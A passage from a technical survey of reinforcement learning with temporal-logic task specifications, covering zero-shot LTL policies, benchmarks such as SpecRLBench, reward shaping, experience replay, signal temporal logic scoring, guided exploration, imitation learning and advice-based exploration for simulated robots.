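*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues that the policy should see only its current subgoal, because a policy trained on short sequences of subgoals receives unfamiliar input when a formula produces a long one. Showing the policy only the current subgoal avoids this problem, however long the formula is.

GenZ-LTL treats the labels to avoid as a hard constraint. Like Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, it learns to predict how bad the worst future violation will be. It weighs this prediction against progress using a penalty that it adjusts separately for each state.

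The method also simplifies what the robot observes. In the test environment ZoneEnv, a robot moves among coloured zones and has a distance sensor for each colour. Once the subgoal is fixed, the colours no longer matter, only whether the robot should reach or avoid them. Software therefore gives the robot two sets of distances, one for the zone to reach and one for the zones to avoid. If yellow and magenta are both forbidden and lie 2 and 5 metres away in a given direction, the robot receives only the smaller distance, 2 metres. Without this step, the researchers' simplest code for a subgoal needs one bit for each basic fact and one for each possible label, which comes to 20 bits for four colours and 4,108 for twelve letters.

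Some subgoals are impossible, and the agent can't detect this beforehand. If GenZ-LTL hasn't reached a subgoal after somewhat more steps than any subgoal took at the end of training, it tries another. In one test, the robot had to reach either a magenta zone or a place that was both blue and green, without touching yellow first. The blue and green zones were nearby but didn't overlap, so the second option was impossible. The other methods tended to get stuck there, while GenZ-LTL moved on to magenta.

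On the harder formulas in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 87% for Jackermeier and Abate's policy. In LetterWorld, the figures were 95% and 76%. On endless tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL broke the safety rule in 3% to 7% of runs, and the older policy broke it in 13% to 39%.

Giving up doesn't help once a robot has locked itself in. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may report failure on a formula the robot could have satisfied by choosing its subgoals differently. They suggest trying the possible subgoal sequences one after another if the robot can restart in the same environment.

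### Building *a* ∧ *b* from *a* and *b*

Both approaches have trouble when many facts can be true at once. With four facts, "*a* but not *c*" covers four different labels: {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*}. A policy that receives these labels as a list can't easily infer that *b* and *d* are irrelevant, and each additional fact can double the list's length.

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replace the list with the shortest equivalent formula, here *a* ∧ ¬*c*. Software writes each formula as a set of alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of facts and negated facts. The network then computes

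$$z = f_{\lor}\Big(\sum_i f_{\land}\Big(\sum_j e_{ij}\Big)\Big),$$

where e_ij is a learned vector for the *j*th fact in the *i*th alternative, with an extra transformation if the fact is negated, and the two functions *f* are also learned. The same vector for *a* appears in every formula that mentions *a*, so what the agent learns about reaching *a* and about reaching *b* can help it reach *a* ∧ *b*. A separate mechanism adjusts the current subgoal's vector in light of later subgoals, with less weight on distant ones.

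The researchers tested this in a simulated warehouse where a robot can carry a crate, a vase or both. They trained the policy on conjunctions of at most two facts and tested it on conjunctions of three, such as carrying both objects in region A. The new policy succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs on six such tasks. Jackermeier and Abate's earlier policy succeeded in 70% to 78% of runs on the three simpler tasks, but in only 4% to 12% on those where the robot also had to put both objects down in the same region. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 45% to 77% of runs, without its simplified observations because they don't suit this environment.

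Skills are not guaranteed to combine in this way. A robot may be able to reach blue places and green places even if no place is both blue and green. The method assumes that the engineer knows a little about the environment, namely which combinations of facts can occur.

### When one goal destroys another

The same researchers built a version of ZoneEnv to test whether an agent plans ahead. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode. To visit both colours, it has to go to green first, but the formula F *purple* ∧ F *green* doesn't specify this order.

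| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | Structured formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit purple and green | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| Visit purple or red, then green | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| Visit purple; also red, then yellow, then green without touching red again on the way | 13% | 47% | 81% |

On the simplest task, GenZ-LTL succeeded about as often as it would have by choosing the order at random. As in the locked room, a policy that sees only its current subgoal cannot learn the right order, however long it trains.

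On tasks that needed no such foresight, GenZ-LTL was often quicker. On one of them, it succeeded in 92% of runs and took 179 steps on average, while the structured policy succeeded in 93% and took 222. Without the simplified observations, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 81% of runs and took 281 steps. Its speed therefore seems to come from the simpler observations and not from ignoring later subgoals.

The argument about long sequences has also weakened, because Jackermeier and colleagues trained their policy on sequences of at most two subgoals and it still had high success rates on sequences of up to twelve. Working on one subgoal at a time causes only some detours if the robot can undo every move that the formula permits, but the policy needs information about what comes next if a permitted move can make a later goal unreachable.

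### How well the policies generalise

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on a common set of tasks. The benchmark has 19 environment variants based on LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a robot arm with seven joints. The variants differ in the type of robot, its sensors, how much of the environment it can observe and whether the zones move. Besides the methods already described, the comparison includes RAD-embeddings, which trains a network to encode finite automata before training the policy.

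The researchers tested each method on formulas like those in its training and on unfamiliar ones. The success rates were:

| Method | LetterWorld: familiar / unfamiliar | ZoneEnv: familiar / unfamiliar | Robot arm: familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% / 1% | 58% / 4% | 37% / 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% / 66% | 85% / 63% | 90% / 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% / 79% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% |
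| DeepLTL | 83% / 70% | 84% / 71% | 98% / 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 94% | 98% / 96% | 100% / 100% |

Some of the decline may occur because the unfamiliar formulas are longer, not because they are unfamiliar. Successful runs on them took about twice as many steps. An agent that completes each subgoal with probability 0.95 will complete three in a row 86% of the time but eight in a row only 66% of the time, even if it has practised them all. Length alone cannot explain LTL2Action's decline, which is far too large.

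In an endless task where the robot had to keep visiting five letters and never touch six others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL both use a threshold to decide which dangers to avoid, and a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another.

Success also fell as the researchers lengthened the sequences or added labels to avoid, and the added labels reduced even GenZ-LTL's success. Offering more alternative targets lowered the success of LTL2Action and DeepLTL, probably because the resulting inputs were unfamiliar, even though extra targets should make a task easier. In LetterWorld, where software can compute the shortest route, every method took longer than necessary on the tasks with labels to avoid. Basic facts that never appeared in training remain largely unexplored.

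GenZ-LTL's lead is on a benchmark built by the group that developed it, and the variants are not designed to test cases where one goal destroys another. The comparison also leaves out the structured formulas and newer methods such as SemLTL. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a later benchmark suite, describes SemLTL as giving each automaton state a description based on the meaning of its formulas, so that equivalent states of different automata look the same to the policy.

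### Learning the labels as well

All these policies need to be given a labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that receives only images, the formula and a reward. The reward is 1 when the run has satisfied the formula, −1 when it has violated it and 0 otherwise. The agent has to learn which images show *a* and which show *d*.

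A classifier assigns each image a probability for every label, and the automaton processes these probabilities instead of a definite label. Suppose the robot is looking for *a*, and the classifier gives the current image 0.6 for *a*, 0.3 for *d* and 0.1 for neither. The automaton is then in its next state with probability 0.6, the failure state with probability 0.3 and its old state with probability 0.1. If the reward is −1, the prediction was poor, and training shifts the classifier towards *d* for that image. Over a longer run, the correction passes back through all the earlier images.

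A single task may not be enough to tell the labels apart. If the robot only has to visit both *a* and *b*, in either order, a classifier that swaps the two predicts every reward correctly. A second task that requires *a* before *b* exposes the error. Pannacci and colleagues found that training on many formulas gave the classifier enough information even though rewards were rare. Earlier versions of the technique had struggled with such rare rewards on single tasks.

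An agent that combined the classifier with LTL2Action was tested in a grid world similar to the game *Minecraft* and in a continuous navigation task. On new formulas, it did almost as well as an agent given the true labels, and much better than the only earlier method for this problem, which Kuo and colleagues published in 2020. The technique covers only co-safe formulas, such as ¬*d* U *a*. The rewards must also come from someone who can judge whether a run satisfied the formula, so training still requires the labels, even though they are hidden from the agent.

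### Several agents under one formula

A formula can also apply to a group. F (*b*₁ ∧ *b*₂) requires two robots to be at *b* at the same time, so neither can satisfy it alone. Hammond and colleagues (2021) were among several groups that used temporal logic to guide agents learning in a shared environment. *SpecRLBench* tests whether policies trained on single robots can follow group formulas without further training. A central coordinator takes the shortest path through the automaton for the whole group and gives each robot its share of every subgoal. When the robots had independent tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs and DeepLTL in 63%. When they had to meet, the rates were 69% and 51%. The robots can't communicate, so these methods can't handle tasks in which one robot must wait for another to finish part of its work. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) also uses a central planner, which searches for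 a sequence of reach-avoid subgoals for the group, while each robot carries out its part with its own policy. It handled unfamiliar formulas, both finite and endless, and remained effective as the number of robots grew, but the central planner may become a bottleneck in larger groups.

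## Getting a signal when success is rare

Suppose the robot has to reach five places in order, one in each fifth of an episode, and random behaviour reaches the next place with probability 0.1. Random behaviour then completes the task with probability 0.1⁵, so the first success takes 100,000 episodes on average. If only success earns a reward and all estimates start at 0, Q-learning's estimates stay at 0 until then. The reward schemes for infinite runs don't help, because they determine which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds its first reward.

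If the agent received a signal at each place and mastered that subgoal before going on, it would need about ten attempts per place, or fifty in all. Real learning is slower, but the difference explains why so much research goes into giving the agent earlier signals.

### Rewarding progress through the automaton

A designer can add a bonus for every change of automaton state that brings the robot closer to acceptance, but a fixed bonus is easy to exploit. If picking up a crate moves the automaton forward and putting it down moves it back, a robot that earns 1 per pick-up can keep collecting the bonus by lifting and dropping the same crate forever.

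Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each automaton state *q* a number Φ(*q*), its potential, and a step from *q* to *q′* earns an extra γΦ(*q′*) − Φ(*q*). With a potential of 0 before the pick-up and 1 after it, lifting the crate earns γ. Dropping it on the next step earns −1, which discounting turns into −γ, so the robot gains nothing. Over a run of *N* steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way:

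$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(q_{t+1})-\Phi(q_t)\big)=\gamma^{N}\Phi(q_N)-\Phi(q_0).$$

The agent can't influence the initial potential Φ(*q*₀), and the final potential term vanishes as *N* grows, so the best policy stays the same. In short episodes, the designer has to set the final potential to zero, or the agent may learn to end in a high-potential state instead of finishing the task.

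In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) proposed computing the potentials from the automaton itself. They treat the automaton as a random process that initially moves to each possible next state with equal probability, and they use the expected reward from each state as its potential. In the five-place task, the process can stay where it is, advance or fail. When it leaves a state, it is as likely to fail as to advance, so each state is worth half as much as the next. If finishing is worth 1, the potentials are 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Reaching the first place gives a reward of 1/32, and entering *d* after the fourth gives a penalty of 1/2. Without a failure state, the process would always finish and all the potentials would be equal, so the method adds an artificial failure state if the automaton has none.

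The initial guess that the robot advances on one step in three is usually too high for a real robot, so the method combines it with counts of what happens. In the grid experiments, the guess had the weight of 1,000 observed steps, so after 9,000 real steps without an advance, the estimated chance of advancing would still be about 3.3%. Counts alone would give an estimate of zero, and the signal would disappear. The counts measure only how often the automaton changes state, not where an action leads, so they don't amount to a world model.

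In grid worlds, the method's advantage grew with corridor length or the number of zones the robot had to visit. The results were noisier on a simulated robot arm, a quadruped and a running robot. The method was competitive on easier tasks and tended to outperform the alternatives on harder ones.

Bagatella and colleagues use Voloshin and colleagues' scheme, which applies a discount only when the robot reaches an accepting state. A robot that reaches four places and then parks therefore keeps its bonus without further discounting. Their proof that shaping preserves the best policy covers only policies that keep the robot reaching accepting states, so that the discount eventually shrinks to zero.

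### Replaying the same experience

Suppose the robot enters the fifth place while it is still looking for the first. The automaton's state doesn't change, but the same step would have completed the task if the robot had already visited the other four. Counterfactual replay, the general name for Shao's imagined steps, stores a copy of the step for every automaton state, including the one where only the fifth place remains. If random behaviour enters the fifth place in one segment out of ten, the agent has its first rewarded example after about ten segments instead of 100,000 episodes. It can then use the value of having only the fifth place left to learn from copies of steps into the fourth, and so on back to the first.

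The technique needs no model of the floor, because a step moves the robot in the same way whatever the automaton state is. But it can't produce a rewarded example of entering the fifth place if the robot has never been there. Bagatella and colleagues add that the technique doesn't discourage the agent from exploring a forbidden area. It can also pair a position with an automaton state that could never occur there, which may mislead a neural network that generalises between examples.

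Hindsight replay, which Manganaris and colleagues also used, instead changes the goal, so that a failed run counts as a success at reaching wherever the robot ended up. Hindsight replay requires the policy to take the goal as input and the software to be able to turn any state into a goal. The second is difficult if a goal is just a name such as *a*.

In *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), the formula itself contains the arithmetic. "Near *a*" becomes

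$$(x-x_a)^2+(y-y_a)^2<r^2,$$

and a general-purpose solver checks whether it holds. The engineer doesn't have to program a labelling function and can set a new goal by changing *x*ₐ and *y*ₐ. The method copies each run for every automaton state and then adds a hindsight version of each copy, so an automaton with six states gives twelve artificial runs for every real one.

The researchers tested this on four tasks in which a simulated car drives around a parking lot, with 20 training runs per method. Counterfactual replay alone worked well with larger automata but helped little when the goal was hard to find. Hindsight replay alone did well on some tasks with hard-to-find goals but was barely better than ordinary learning on the other tasks. The combination was best or close to best on every task, and it was the only method that learned a successful policy on one of the hardest.

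### Scoring how close a run came

Signal temporal logic replaces yes-or-no facts with measurements, such as the distance to *a*, and gives each run a score. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size measures by how much. "Always" takes the lowest score over the run, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts' scores.

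Suppose the robot must come within 1 metre of *a* and always stay more than 0.5 metres from a hazard. If it gets to 0.7 metres from *a* and never comes closer than 0.9 metres to the hazard, the run scores min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.3. If it keeps clear of the hazard but gets no closer than 4 metres to *a*, the run scores −3. If it gets to 2 metres instead, the run scores −1. Both of these last two runs fail, but the agent can learn that the second was better.

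*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) arranges such formulas as the leaves of a tree. The other nodes specify whether tasks must happen in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or repeatedly. To score a sequence, software tries every point where the first task could end and the second begin. It scores each split by the lower of the two tasks' scores and keeps the highest-scoring split. A parallel node can require any three of five targets, whereas an LTL formula has to list every combination.

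The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score of the run so far. After a safety violation, this reward stays at zero whatever the robot does next, because the score is a running minimum and can't rise again. The reward therefore also includes a penalty for every step on which the robot violates the rule. The agent trains on the leaves before the whole tree, which is a form of curriculum learning.

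They trained each method 20 times for 2 million steps and measured how often the resulting policies satisfied the specification:

| Reward | Two places in order | The same pair three times | Reach and avoid, grid | Reach and avoid, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for success | 2% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| For acceptance (Hahn and colleagues) | 95% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| Graded score | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
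| Behaviour tree | 100% | 99% | 85% | 64% |

A graded score was enough when there was nothing to avoid. On the continuous task with hazards, removing the curriculum cut the success rate from 64% to 37%, and removing the safety penalty cut it to zero. Even the full method was unreliable on this task, where eight of the 20 policies succeeded in at least 90% of episodes and two never succeeded.

The experiments also depart from the theory behind the reward, which assumes that the reward and the learner use the same discount factor. The main results use 1 for the reward and 0.995 for the learner. When the researchers set both to 0.995, success on the continuous task dropped to zero.

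### When a near miss beats success

Averaging graded scores can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the robot only has to come within 1 metre of *a*, so that a run's score is 1 minus its closest distance in metres. Compare four policies on a slippery floor:

| Closest distance to *a* | Average score | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 m | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0 m in 80% of runs, 1.1 m in the rest | 0.78 | 0.8 |
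| Always 1.1 m | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 m in 90% of runs, 6 m in the rest | −0.41 | 0.9 |

The highest-scoring policy fails one time in five, even though another never fails. Of the last two policies, the one that always stops 10 centimetres short scores higher than the one that succeeds 90% of the time. A near miss subtracts only 0.1 from the score, while a failure by 5 metres outweighs many narrow successes.

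Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that a policy with wide margins and occasional violations can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly. They prove that the satisfaction probability is at least the average score, after any safety penalties, divided by the highest possible score. In this example, that guarantees 78% for the policy with occasional violations but only 10% for the one that always succeeds. However, the policy with the highest score satisfies the specification with probability 1 if the environment is deterministic, the agent has finitely many actions, and every starting state has at least one run with a positive score.

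### Steering exploration with a learned map

The agent can also keep the original reward and explore more sensibly. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024), the agent usually takes the action it currently considers best, as in ordinary Q-learning. When it explores, it sometimes takes a random action and sometimes one that should advance the automaton. It finds the second kind of action as follows:

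1. Before training, software counts how many transitions separate each automaton state from an accepting one, leaving out transitions that would require the robot to be in two places at once.
2. The agent looks for cells whose labels would bring the automaton one transition closer.
3. It plans a shortest route to such a cell on a map of the floor, avoiding cells that would move the automaton anywhere else.
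4. It takes the action most likely to lead to the next cell on that route.

The map comes from counting the outcomes of past actions, so the agent does learn a world model. It uses the model only to explore, and Q-learning still determines the final policy. An error in the map can therefore waste time, but it doesn't make a bad policy look good. In some tests, the researchers stopped updating the map after 30 or 100 episodes, and performance hardly changed.

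The suggested direction can be poor even if the map is accurate. Suppose one exit is two steps away and each step succeeds with probability 0.7, while another is four steps away and each step always succeeds. The agent heads for the nearer exit, which it reaches in two steps with probability 0.49.

The method's advantage grew with the size of the product. Ordinary exploration typically caught up with steered exploration after a few thousand episodes when the product had fewer than 10,000 states, but it stayed well behind on larger products. A fully model-based method was faster on small products but ran out of memory above about 15,000 states, while the new method handled hundreds of thousands.

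A table of counts is impractical when positions are continuous. Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, therefore train a neural network to suggest the exploratory action. Before reinforcement learning begins, they simulate each of the robot's 23 actions 20 times from many positions and record which action brings the robot closest to a given goal without too much risk. The network is a partial model of the environment, and training it requires a simulator that can start from any chosen position.

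With three to five obstacles and three regions to visit, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, did better than the new method. With ten to twelve obstacles, the standard algorithms almost never succeeded, while the new method succeeded in 72.5% of runs in its training environments and 63% in new ones. On an endless task, success meant reaching accepting states at least twice in 500 steps without a violation. The new method succeeded in 88.3% of runs in its training environments and 42.5% in new ones, where the other algorithms never succeeded.

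### Differentiating through a simulator

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres ahead, with grass just beyond it. Braking at any constant rate from 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared works. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it ends up on the grass and the agent receives no reward, and so no signal that it should brake harder.

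*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses a simulator that computes how a small change in an action would change the next state. It also replaces true-or-false labels with probabilities. If *g* is the margin by which a fact holds, the fact counts as true with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), which is 0.5 at the boundary. Each automaton state then has a probability, as with Pannacci and colleagues' image classifier, and the agent can calculate how a change in braking would affect its reward.

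This method relies on a model much more than the exploration methods do, because the simulator has to supply derivatives of the physics as well as next states.

Algorithms that used the derivatives learned faster and reached higher returns than standard ones in tests on a cart with a pole and three robots with legs. On the cart, they came close to the best possible return within 20 million steps, while soft actor-critic had learned nothing useful after 100 million in any of its five runs. The derivative-based algorithms did much worse with ordinary labels, so their gains depended on the soft labels.

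Soft labels can also reward near misses. Suppose the task is G F *a*, and the robot rests forever at a spot where *a* is false but has a soft probability of 0.01. Under the two-discount scheme, with factors of 0.99 at acceptances and 0.99999 elsewhere, its return is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.01}{0.01\times 0.01+0.99\times 0.00001}\approx 0.91,$$

although it never satisfies the formula. A small chance at every step adds up over an endless run. Bozkurt and colleagues give a bound on the difference between soft and exact returns that would be 0.5 here, so the bound appears to need a further condition on the discount factors. Labels that are exactly 0 outside a narrow margin would avoid the problem for robots beyond that margin.

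### Learning the memory from success and failure

An agent can also learn what to remember without an automaton. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026), a neural network called the predictor reads the run so far and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features. Software checks each completed run against the specification, which provides feedback on the predictor's estimate. The predictor isn't a world model because it doesn't forecast the next state.

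The features can provably replace the automaton state if different states lead to chances of success that differ by more than four times the predictor's largest error. This condition is demanding when success is rare. In the five-place task, a random policy succeeds with probability 0.00001 from the start and 0.0001 after the first place, so the error would have to be below about 0.00002. The architecture gives the agent a memory but doesn't make the first success easier to find.

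The method weights each run by the exponential of ten times its reward to learn more from rare successes. On a simulated quadruped that had to keep visiting landmarks while avoiding another robot, it reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER, a 2024 method that rewards progress through the automaton, and 0.057 for Voloshin and colleagues' method. The new method was the slowest of the three to converge because it had neither the automaton state nor any reward for progress.

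The new method has a clearer advantage on tasks that no finite automaton can represent. In one grid world, the agent had to complete one errand any number of times and then a second errand the same number of times, with a higher reward for higher counts. Even an automaton that counts only to 15 needs 137 states. Using that automaton, CyclER reached a count of 2. The new method reached 9 in four of its five training runs and 1 in the other. Without the exponential weighting, it never got past 1.

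## Teachers, demonstrations and coaches

A learner can also get help from outside its own runs. A helper can choose what the learner practises next, pass on values from an earlier agent, demonstrate the task or comment on the learner's behaviour. These kinds of help differ in how much the helper must know about the environment, from almost nothing to a great deal, and in whether the helper's mistakes limit what the learner can achieve.

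### A teacher that picks the next subgoal

Suppose the robot must fetch one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. The automaton has one route through each key, but the formula doesn't specify which key is closer to the door. An agent that masters every edge of the automaton wastes practice on one of the routes.

Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a teacher to avoid this waste. Each edge is a reach-avoid subgoal with its own policy, and the teacher keeps a value V(*e*) for every edge *e* that the student can currently practise. Training repeats four steps:

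1. The teacher usually picks the edge with the highest value, and occasionally a random one.
2. The student practises that edge for a short time, far too short to master it.
3. The teacher updates the edge's value to α*g* + (1 − α)V(*e*), where *g* is the student's average return during this practice and α is a learning rate.
4. If the student now succeeds often enough and has stopped improving, the teacher retires the edge and adds the edges that come next. It also drops any edge that is useful only for getting to where the student can already go.

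With α = 0.5, an edge's value rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after a batch with an average return of 0.6. Quick successes bring higher returns than slow ones, so the teacher favours subgoals that the student reaches often and quickly. If the door is close to the second key and far from the first, the value of the edge from the second key to the door rises earlier. Once the student can open the door that way, the teacher drops the edge from the first key to the door.

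In a grid version of this task, the student needed 2.72 million interactions on average. DIRL, an earlier method that practises each edge for a fixed number of steps, needed 5.47 million. Shukla and colleagues also tested a version of DIRL that stops practising an edge once the student has mastered it, and this version needed 4.06 million. The teacher's choice of edges therefore saved about a third of the interactions compared with this version, and the rest of the improvement over the original DIRL came from ending practice on mastered edges. All three methods ended with success rates of 94% to 96%. Four methods that didn't train a separate policy for each edge succeeded at most 5% of the time after 50 million interactions.

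The advantage carried over to a simulated wheeled robot and a robot arm. In a search-and-rescue task with 24 possible orders of subgoals, the student reached an 87% success rate after 8.61 million interactions.

The teacher needs the automaton, the labelling function and the student's returns, but it doesn't need to know how the environment responds to actions. However, if the student happens to master the longer route first, the teacher permanently drops the shorter one. Shukla and colleagues suggest making the shorter route's edges less likely instead of removing them, so the student could still find the best route in the long run.

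The teacher also can't prevent the earlier mistake with the two rooms labelled *a*, where the nearer one locks behind the robot. Both rooms belong to the same edge, so the student learns to enter the nearer one, and no later choice of edge can get the robot out.

The paper states that the finished chain of policies succeeds with at least the threshold probability. But if each edge meets the threshold only on its own, the whole chain may fall below it, because the chance of failure grows with every edge.

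### Values from an agent that has already learned

A robot that has learned a task in a small warehouse can't transfer its table of action values to a robot in a larger one, because the cells are different. But if both robots have the same specification, they share an automaton. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, therefore transfer values for automaton transitions. The method averages the first robot's action values over all the steps on which its automaton read label σ in state *q*, which gives $\bar Q(q,\sigma)$.

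When the second robot makes the same transition, it moves its own estimate towards

$$\beta\,\bar Q(q,\sigma) + (1-\beta)\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{u'}Q((s',q'),u')\,\big],\qquad \beta=\rho^{\,n(q,\sigma)},$$

where *n*(*q*, σ) is the number of times it has made that transition and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The bracket is the ordinary Q-learning target.

Suppose ρ = 0.9, the borrowed value for picking up a key is 6, and the second robot's own target is 0 because it has never finished the task. After ten pick-ups, β is about 0.35 and the combined target is about 2.1, so the target still favours fetching the key. After fifty, β is about 0.005 and the target comes almost entirely from the robot's own experience. Each transition has its own count, so the borrowed value fades quickly for common moves across the floor and lasts longer for rare events such as picking up the key.

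This fading lets the second robot surpass the first. A poor borrowed value slows its learning but has almost no effect after enough visits. But if the value is so low that the robot avoids the transition, the visit count hardly grows and only random exploration can correct the error.

Alinejad and colleagues trained the first agents on grids of between 5×5 and 8×8 cells and the second agents on grids of up to 20×20. In all four environments, agents with borrowed values collected more reward per step than agents without them. In a separate test, the researchers scored each of 200 unfinished runs by adding up the borrowed values along it. An agent that continued from the end points of the higher-scoring half completed the task 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the lower-scoring half.

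The reward *r* in this method also comes from the automaton. Software ranks pairs of runs by how many subgoals they completed and how close they ended to the next one, and a reward model learns to give the higher-ranked run a higher total reward. The engineer doesn't have to choose the size of each reward, but the software needs the location of the next subgoal, which a robot in an unknown building would have to discover.

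Rankings also leave out how much better one run is than another. Suppose one policy always gets halfway, while another completes the task half the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The first policy is better if getting halfway is worth 0.9 of a full success but worse if it is worth 0.1, yet the runs are ranked the same way in both cases. The paper's proof that the learned policy is close to the best one assumes that the learned totals are close to the true ones, not just in the right order.

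### Cutting demonstrations at accepting states

An expert can demonstrate only a finite number of deliveries, even if the task requires infinitely many. This can cause a problem in a common form of imitation learning, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's states from the robot's, and the robot earns more reward in states that resemble the expert's. If a demonstration ends at *a*, the cells around *a* may earn the highest rewards, and the robot can then collect them by staying nearby instead of making another delivery.

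*Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fan and Zhu) splits both the demonstrations and the agent's own runs at every accepting state, so that each piece ends at one. The agent can then reuse the same demonstrated piece as a guide each time it has to reach an accepting state again. The method also fixes the value of an accepting state at 1/(1 − γ), the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step forever.

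On the way there, a separate discriminator for each automaton state *q* provides the reward

$$R(s,q)=\frac{k(q)+\tfrac13\tanh f_q(s)}{N(q)}.$$

Here *f_q*(*s*) is the discriminator's score for the environment state *s*, *k*(*q*) is the number of stages already completed, and *N*(*q*) is the number needed for acceptance. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward in a later stage is always higher than in an earlier one. With three stages, the reward in the last one is between 0.56 and 0.78 per step. At γ = 0.99, staying there forever gives a return of at most about 78, while acceptance gives 100, so the agent does better by finishing.

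Fan and Zhu tested the method on nine tasks, with only five demonstrations for each. In tasks that repeat, no demonstration visited an accepting state more than twice. One task was to drive a simulated car repeatedly around a circular track, passing through two zones on each lap. The trained agent completed three to four laps in 500 steps, while agents trained with other methods struggled to complete one. Those methods included Voloshin's and Bagatella's, which use no demonstrations, and several standard imitation methods, which used the same five.

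Without the cuts, the agent failed the driving task and a task in which a simulated two-legged runner has to keep flipping over. Removing the stages slowed learning on most tasks but worked very well for the flips. With stages, the agent sometimes ended up standing on its back leg, without enough momentum to flip.

The demonstrations contain only states, so the expert doesn't have to describe the environment or even record its actions, but it does have to be able to do the task. Fan and Zhu produced their demonstrations by designing a detailed reward for each stage and training a policy on it, so the five examples themselves required a good deal of reinforcement learning.

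The agent can keep going long after the demonstrations end, but its reward still encourages it to follow the expert's route, and the method isn't designed for poor demonstrations. The fixed value at acceptance also doesn't account for what happens afterwards, so the demonstrations have to teach the agent to avoid delivery points that lock behind it.

### Advice that experience can overrule

So far the formula has been the task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula as advice from a coach, while ordinary rewards define the task. In their grid world, each step costs 1, stepping on a nail costs 10, and reaching a locked door with the key earns 1,000. A coach might advise

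$$\mathrm{F}\,(\textit{key}\land \mathrm{X\,F}\,\textit{door})\;\land\;\mathrm{G}\,\neg\textit{nail},$$

which means "get the key, then go to the door, and keep off the nails".

The learner is a version of R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a world model, so this method isn't model-free. R-MAX assumes that any action it hasn't tried enough leads to the highest possible reward, and in practice it heads for the nearest such action. With advice, the agent instead heads for the one that seems closest to advancing the advice automaton, and leaves actions that seem to violate the advice until last. If it steps on a nail anyway, the software returns the automaton to its previous state, so the advice still applies to the other nails.

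To follow "get the key", the agent needs some indication of which way the key is. The researchers gave it the grid distance to each object, ignoring walls. The coach must therefore use words that the agent can connect to places, but neither needs the transition probabilities.

Advice changes only the order in which the agent explores. The agent eventually tries every action it can reach, then computes its policy from the learned model without consulting the advice. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment the agent converges to an optimal policy however bad the advice is. The same group's earlier *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also claimed that the agent would reach a near-optimal policy in stochastic environments, but the later paper leaves that case open.

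To test this, the researchers told the agent to visit every nail. Its early policies followed the advice and earned less than policies based on better advice, but the agent still converged to the best policy. Another agent got the sensible advice to get the key and go to the door. It soon found a route, but the route crossed some nails. It then took longer to find the best policy than an agent with no advice, which had explored its surroundings more systematically.

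Ten random maps were much harder. Each had four rooms, locked doors and holes that ended the episode. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice about keys and doors didn't help by itself, because the agent always fell into a hole first. The agent did best when it also had advice to avoid holes and nails.

The agent can recover from bad advice only because it eventually tries everything, including stepping into every hole it can reach. A robot that can't survive a fall therefore needs a mentor instead of a coach.

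### Punishments derived from a rule book

Laws and ethical codes contain definitions and exceptions that are awkward to write in temporal logic. For example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe. An engineer could write all this as one formula, but would have to work out by hand how the rules interact.

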